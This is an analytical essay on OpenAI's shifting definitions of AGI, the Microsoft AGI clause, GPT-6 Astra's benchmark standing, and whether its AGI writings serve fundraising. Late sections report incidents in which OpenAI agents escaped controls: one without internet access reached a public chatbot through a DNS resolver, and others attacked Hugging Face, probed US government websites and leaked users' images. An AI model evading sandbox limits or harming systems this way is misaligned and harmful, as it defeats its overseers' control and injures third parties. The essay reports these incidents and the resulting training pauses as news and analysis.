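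A month later, Altman's *Three Observations* set a lower bar than the Charter. It described AI working "at human level" rather than AI that could "outperform" humans, referred to "many fields" rather than "most economically valuable work", and dropped the requirement of autonomy. By August he had become less enthusiastic about the term itself. When CNBC asked whether GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, brought the world closer to AGI, he replied that the term was not very useful, according to CNBC's report as reposted by Newsio (2025). Others in the industry were also backing away from AGI. Fortune (2025) noted that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

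That October, Altman said OpenAI would aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. This target was more useful than AGI because OpenAI can count the research tasks its systems complete.

The "personal AGI" of June 2026 is the oddest entry in the table. Altman and Pachocki also write of a "transition to the post-AGI world", so their plan treats AGI as both a future turning point and a product for each person to own. They say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that AI should help people pursue their own goals. An assistant could do that without being highly autonomous or outperforming anyone, the two requirements in the Charter's definition.

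### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would therefore lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

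The arrangement suited a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission because Microsoft could make money from the early products while OpenAI kept control of the technology that mattered most. But according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. A declaration would have freed OpenAI from its largest partner's claims. Microsoft, which put in more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards, would have lost access to the most valuable models it had helped to finance, and it reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

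The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. This makes more sense as a repayment condition than as a definition of intelligence, since a narrow program that was very good at trading shares might meet it. OpenAI's investors had capped returns at the time, and the condition gave Microsoft some protection by keeping OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights until its technology could pay those returns in full. The companies could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met the condition, because it depended on what the systems were able to earn, not what they had earned.

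During this period, Altman added a footnote to *Three Observations* saying that by using the term AGI he did not intend "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" governing OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly and said it was there to pre-empt journalists looking for clicks. But there was good reason for it, because the essay said that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view and defined AGI far more loosely than the reported profit test did. Without a disclaimer, either company's lawyers might have cited his words in a dispute over whether AGI had arrived.

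On 28 October 2025 the two companies moved the final decision to outsiders. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. A declaration would also cost Microsoft less:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came sooner.
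- The revenue-sharing agreement would end when the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud would last until AGI.

OpenAI therefore still stood to gain money and freedom by declaring AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose. The announcement did not specify which definition the panel would apply. On the same day, OpenAI removed the profit cap on which the reported $100 billion figure was based. Yet in February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition was unchanged.

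OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his new principles. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The immediate cause was that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The change gave each side some certainty, but it left no obvious purpose for the expert panel, which had been the only outside body with a formal role in judging whether OpenAI had built AGI.

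### Has OpenAI declared AGI?

Early in 2026, while the clause was still in force, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (TechYes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, 2026).

The claims became bolder after April. In August OpenAI's chief futurist argued that society might already have crossed into an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee (2026), in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Altman was more cautious that month. His forecast of an internal AGI by the end of the year implied that OpenAI did not have one yet.

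Brockman went further at the launch of Astra on 3 September, telling reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide for themselves and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

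OpenAI does not appear to have made a formal declaration since. On 2 December Altman said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026)). His own deadline for an internal AGI is less than four weeks away.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Astra falls well short of the Charter's definition. The best available evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. Astra met that standard on about 21% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Charter's standard is higher because it requires AGI to outperform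 humans. Freelance projects may not represent office work in general, but the index also leaves out physical and face-to-face jobs, where a computer program would presumably do worse.

OpenAI's own research gives a second estimate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure. GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, would bear directly on the Charter's definition, but TechRepublic noticed that the company left it out of the launch materials.

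Astra may not stay below the Charter's standard for AGI for long. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. That is awkward for Brockman, because it puts a rival's model much closer to the Charter's definition of AGI than the one he was announcing.

He has a better case under the 2023 definition. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems on which the average human tester scored 48%, and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If "smarter" means better at solving hard, self-contained problems, Astra is smarter than nearly everyone. But ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on the tools around the model. Nvidia got 100% by adding memory and other tools to Claude Opus 5, which scored roughly 30% by itself. It is also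 hard to call a model "generally" smarter than humans when it fails most freelance projects.

On OpenAI's five levels, Astra is clearly a chatbot and a reasoner, the first two. It also has some claim to level four, innovation, because it helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Level three, acting for several days, is more doubtful. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each three-hour stretch of a job would have roughly a 2% chance (0.46⁵) of completing five in a row, or about two working days. This estimate is too pessimistic, because agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but it shows how far a middling success rate is from reliable work over days. Level five, doing the work of an organization, is out of reach for a system that usually fails at a single freelance project. Astra has partly reached level four without securely reaching level three, so the levels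 do not really form a single sequence.

Astra easily meets the February 2025 definition, since it solves complex problems at human level in many fields. Nobody has shown that it could earn $100 billion in profit, as the old contract reportedly required. OpenAI gave no test for a "personal AGI", and it released Astra to paying subscribers and business customers, not to everyone on Earth.

### A blurry concept or a convenient one?

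Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, thinks the problem is the concept of AGI itself, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the differences hardly mattered, and people could use the word to point in a general direction. If AI's abilities had then improved evenly, a system would have met every definition at about the same time. But those abilities are jagged, very strong in some areas and weak in others, so today's systems meet some people's definitions but not others'.

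Astra's results fit this account closely, and so do the disagreements among people with no stake in OpenAI's contracts. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who puts generality first, says AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

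Brockman's explanation is similar to Toner's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had expected a point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Toner's account doesn't assume that OpenAI acted in bad faith, which carries some weight because she has little reason to make excuses for the company.

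Vagueness has also been useful to the company, however. The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* suggested in January 2025 that playing down the old definition might help OpenAI escape its exclusive deal with Microsoft, though the $100 billion test could close that route. OpenAI never tried it, which weakens this version of the suspicion. The pattern of 2026 is more telling. Altman withdrew his claim to have built AGI within days when a contract depended on the word, and Brockman made much the same claim once it didn't. Astra's greater ability could account for some of that boldness, but it doesn't explain why he announced an era and declined to make a declaration. He got the headline, that the company had reached AGI, without having to defend any definition. (Siegler's view that AGI has simply become a marketing term is part of the wider charge about fundraising.)

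OpenAI had defined AGI in its Charter, so the unevenness of AI's abilities doesn't excuse Altman's remark on the Big Technology Podcast, quoted by Windows Central, that "we never defined that".

OpenAI probably kept looking for new definitions because the concept of AGI is blurry, and probably never settled on one because leaving it open was convenient. It could have kept the Charter's wording and published a score against it every year. Toner recommends dropping the term and naming specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that can adapt as well as people do. OpenAI has partly done this with its automated researcher, and it published an unflattering 46% success rate. But the Charter's promises, including the stop-and-assist clause, still depend on AGI, and OpenAI remains free to define the term when someone asks it to keep those promises.

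## Are these documents a fundraising narrative?

On the fundraising reading, OpenAI's AGI documents serve mainly to attract capital, staff and political favour. The strongest version of this argument is that OpenAI buys computing on a scale its present sales can't justify, so it needs people to believe in a future product, AGI, that is worth almost any price. On this view, leaving AGI undefined also helps OpenAI raise money, because no investor can prove that it has failed to deliver, and the mission reassures employees and officials who would be warier of an ordinary software company. Meanwhile, OpenAI has dropped the promises that could have cost its investors most, by scrapping the profit cap and leaving the stop-and-assist clause out of its newer principles.

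Critics often conflate three claims: that the documents help OpenAI raise money, that its leaders wrote them for that purpose, and that their contents are false. A hospital's annual appeal can raise money, as the hospital intended, and still describe the patients accurately. Evidence that talking about AGI helps OpenAI raise money therefore does not establish why Altman does it, and a financial motive would not make him wrong about AI.

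Talk of AGI almost certainly helps OpenAI raise money, but the help has limits. By December 2026 the company was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That valuation is about 25 times its annual revenue of roughly $50 billion, so investors would be paying largely for its future. In September, the month Brockman made OpenAI's boldest claim about AGI by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era", the company had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it expected. The safety incidents of that summer may have frightened some of them off, so this is not a clean test of how much AGI talk helps.

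### What the critics allege

The critics are not all making the same claim. In February 2023 VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* likened Altman to a would-be biblical prophet and rewrote "Planning for AGI and beyond" in the style of the Book of Isaiah. The columnist noted Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment and asked whether Altman was a true seer, a false prophet or "just profit", but left the question open. The experts in the column barely mention money. Emily Bender, a linguist, objected that OpenAI thought it was in a position to decide what benefits humanity. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, saw "delusions of grandeur", and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru compared Silicon Valley to a cult that believes in a machine god. People with delusions and most members of cults believe what they say, so if Marcus and Gebru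 are right, Altman was not cynically telling investors a story.

The journalist Karen Hao comes much closer to the fundraising reading in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She allows that the mission may have begun as sincere idealism, but argues that it has since become a formula for gathering power, because it rallies talented people, draws in capital while pushing aside regulation and dissent, and stays vague enough for the leaders to reinterpret as they need. Her argument is about what the mission does for OpenAI, so it could be correct even if Altman believes everything he writes.

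Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" itself as a marketing label and argue that both enthusiasts and doomsayers exaggerate what the technology can do, distracting the public from present harms to workers and public services. The claim about exaggeration has become hard to defend, because a technology that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is not mainly hype, whatever Altman's motives. The point about distraction still holds, since a powerful technology can harm workers too.

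AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) ties the rise of AGI to the industry's search for a way to make money. It points out that the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in December 2015, the month Altman announced OpenAI, and that the end of low rates exposed how few technology startups had a working business. This is a weak explanation of OpenAI's founding, because the laboratory began as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, but it fits the years after 2019 better.

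Two other commentators tie the charge to particular statements. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that the April 2026 principles double as a justification for business decisions that Altman admits look "weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing on relatively little revenue. It added that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, and leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. OpenAI can thus describe itself as decentralising power while it remains the central supplier. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, called AGI a marketing term after Brockman's remark, but he thought the remark was poor marketing because he expected it to feed the public backlash against AI and draw attention away from OpenAI's real technical progress.

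### Do the dates fit?

When "The Intelligence Age" appeared in September 2024, VentureBeat reported that some readers suspected Altman was trying to secure the next funding round. The table lists each of OpenAI's main AGI documents with an event from around the same time involving the company's finances or legal position.

| Document | Date | Nearby funding or legal event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
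| The Charter | 9 April 2018 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company, 11 March 2019 | Event 11 months later |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* | 24 February 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment, reportedly $10 billion, 23 January 2023 | Event 32 days earlier |
| *The Intelligence Age* | 23 September 2024 | OpenAI announces a $6.6 billion round at a $157 billion valuation, 2 October 2024 | Event 9 days later |
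| *Three Observations* | 9 February 2025 | OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a $300 billion valuation, 31 March 2025 | Event 50 days later |
| *Our principles* | 26 April 2026 | New Microsoft contract, 27 April 2026; Musk arrives at court for the trial of his lawsuit, 28 April | Events 1 and 2 days later |
| *Built for broad benefit* | June 2026 | OpenAI announces a confidential filing for a share listing, 8 June 2026 | Same month |
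| *People must remain in control of the future* | 30 November 2026 | Press reports smaller fundraising targets, 1 December 2026 | Event 1 day later |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI has such events often. Counting funding rounds, major contracts, trials and filings, its rate in 2026 is about six a year. If a critic accepts any event within a month of a document, six events can cover the whole year, and every document will match one. If the critic accepts only ten days on either side, the events cover about 120 days, a third of the year, so chance alone would put two or three of the seven documents that close to an event. In the table, three are certainly that close, and the June plan might be a fourth.

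A fundraising pitch normally comes before the deal, but Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond" a month after Microsoft announced its investment. Close timing can also be coincidental. A group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI one day after Altman published "Three Observations", and he can hardly have timed the essay to suit a hostile bid.

Even a striking coincidence leaves the purpose open. Siegler listed the 2024 funding round among the possible reasons for "The Intelligence Age" but thought it likelier that Altman had timed it for the United Nations General Assembly debate, which was about to open. On this account he wanted governments to help with power plants and other infrastructure that money alone couldn't secure. (That would still be self-interest, as Siegler says, but of a political kind.)

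The principles of April 2026 have even more possible explanations. Besides the trial and the Microsoft contract, Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, points to a critical New Yorker investigation three weeks earlier. He also mentions that Altman had apologized the day before to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a gunman had carried out a mass shooting. OpenAI had banned the gunman's ChatGPT account months before the attack but had not alerted the police. The Decoder thought Altman was probably also answering criticism of a deal with the Pentagon. With so many possible prompts, we can infer very little from the document's date about why he wrote it.

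### What the founders wrote in private

Private papers are better evidence of motive than dates, and Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many such papers public. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its main early donor. He left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, after founding a rival AI company. OpenAI published some of the founders' emails in its defence, and Musk's lawyers filed others.

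In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that someone other than Google should get there first. The AGI aim is therefore older than any OpenAI product, which is evidence against the claim that the company invented it to sell chatbots. But this earliest statement of the mission was also a kind of pitch, because Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted.

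In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever emailed his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied that he agreed. The founders were thus willing to state a principle more broadly in public than they understood it in private, partly because it attracted staff. This is the best documentary evidence that OpenAI has used its principles for practical advantage, though it concerns openness and not AGI.

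The second email points the other way. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. In the same message they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. It is hard to see why they would have risked a break with their biggest donor over a technology that did not exist unless they expected it to be built. Their question also shows that insiders, as well as outside critics, have doubted Altman's motives.

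Brockman's private notes from 2017 contain both motives. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also worried that the founders would be lying if they professed commitment to the nonprofit and then converted it a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had picked passages out of context, from a period when Musk was demanding control. The notes show that Brockman wanted to be rich and had scruples about misleading people, but we can't infer from either whether he believed in AGI.

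### What the court decided

The trial did not settle whether the mission was a binding promise. Fortune (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors therefore never reached the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

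Musk's lawsuit could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Michigan Public (2026) reported. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

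Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop has taken over the building and is selling the Picassos. He told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal and that the evidence on charitable trust was strongly in Musk's favour. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk, its first big donor, had given the money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. That argument was about what Musk's gifts entitled him to, not about the duty OpenAI claims to all humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can still enforce the nonprofit's purposes, even if a donor can't.

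### The postponed share listing

The planned share listing shows how hard it is to separate a safety motive from a commercial one. In June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), which would be its first sale of shares to the general public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Three weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman might wait to hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

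In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. This time he said it would come at an "ill-advised moment", given how much work on safety and alignment the company had to do (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The commercial reason had come first, which favours the critics. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two reports, which gave Altman a reason he could not have given in June. Probably both reasons were real. OpenAI went on seeking tens of billions of dollars from private investors, so the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a company with no other way to raise money.

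### Was the September pause a sacrifice?

OpenAI's conduct that same month is a stronger reply. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. A staff member said OpenAI had also stopped all inference (running models to produce output) with its most capable models. Constantin reported that OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

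A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not have made it. A company that cared only about profit would also have had good reason to pause training. OpenAI had already admitted to dozens of incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images. Hours before it announced the pause, it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Another escape during those weeks could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits or new laws.

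The scale of OpenAI's response matters more than the fact that it paused. It stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, were still on hold. Its new rules require staff to suspend activity if they can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Altman warned that the safeguards would use a meaningful amount of computing, according to TechSpot. These are continuing sacrifices of computing, OpenAI's scarcest resource. They make it unlikely that its concern for safety is only talk, but they don't show that it would put safety first without an embarrassing incident to force the issue. Amodei said that Anthropic's November delay was proactive and not a response to a specific security incident (Landymore), whereas OpenAI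 paused both times after an escape.

### Does danger sell?

OpenAI's defenders can also argue that a company trying to raise money would have little reason to warn of catastrophe. Such warnings invite regulation, and OpenAI has asked for some, including the international body it proposed in June (The Decoder). The Charter and Altman's 2024 essay also openly acknowledge that OpenAI needs money. Investors and readers knew that the mission would be expensive, so it would be unfair to call the documents a disguised appeal for funds.

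The critics answer that warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power, since only a very capable product could threaten the world. On one Sunday in September 2026, OpenAI published two posts, one on how AI was speeding up its research and one on the risks of building AI so fast. Fortune (2026) highlighted the boast that OpenAI's agents now produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. An investor could read both posts as good news. The warnings also carry less risk for OpenAI when the government shows little interest in acting on them. That same month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

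This answer has some force, but if reassurances and warnings both count as salesmanship, nothing OpenAI publishes could be evidence against the fundraising reading. The answer is also much less persuasive now that there is a record of the danger. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have little reason to tell federal agencies that its agents had misbehaved on their websites.

Better tests would look at what OpenAI does when its mission and its money conflict. One is whether it funds the safety work it announces. It once promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Harvey, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, writes that the team reportedly received far less and that OpenAI dissolved it before its work was finished. That is evidence for the critics, because OpenAI got credit for a promise it did not fully keep. Evidence against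 them would be a long pause that OpenAI chose without an incident forcing it, or a refusal to release a profitable model. Altman set this standard himself in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), where he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible case that it can control them.

The share listing should provide another test of whether these documents are a fundraising narrative. OpenAI must publish a prospectus before it can sell shares to the public, and US law makes companies liable for material misstatements in it. Altman's essays on superintelligence have not carried that risk. If the prospectus describes AGI as a speculative hope and says little about pauses, OpenAI will have told investors something different from what it told the public. If OpenAI warns shareholders that it may stop training, hold back products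 or assist a competitor at their expense, it will be much harder to argue that the documents are mainly a way to raise money.
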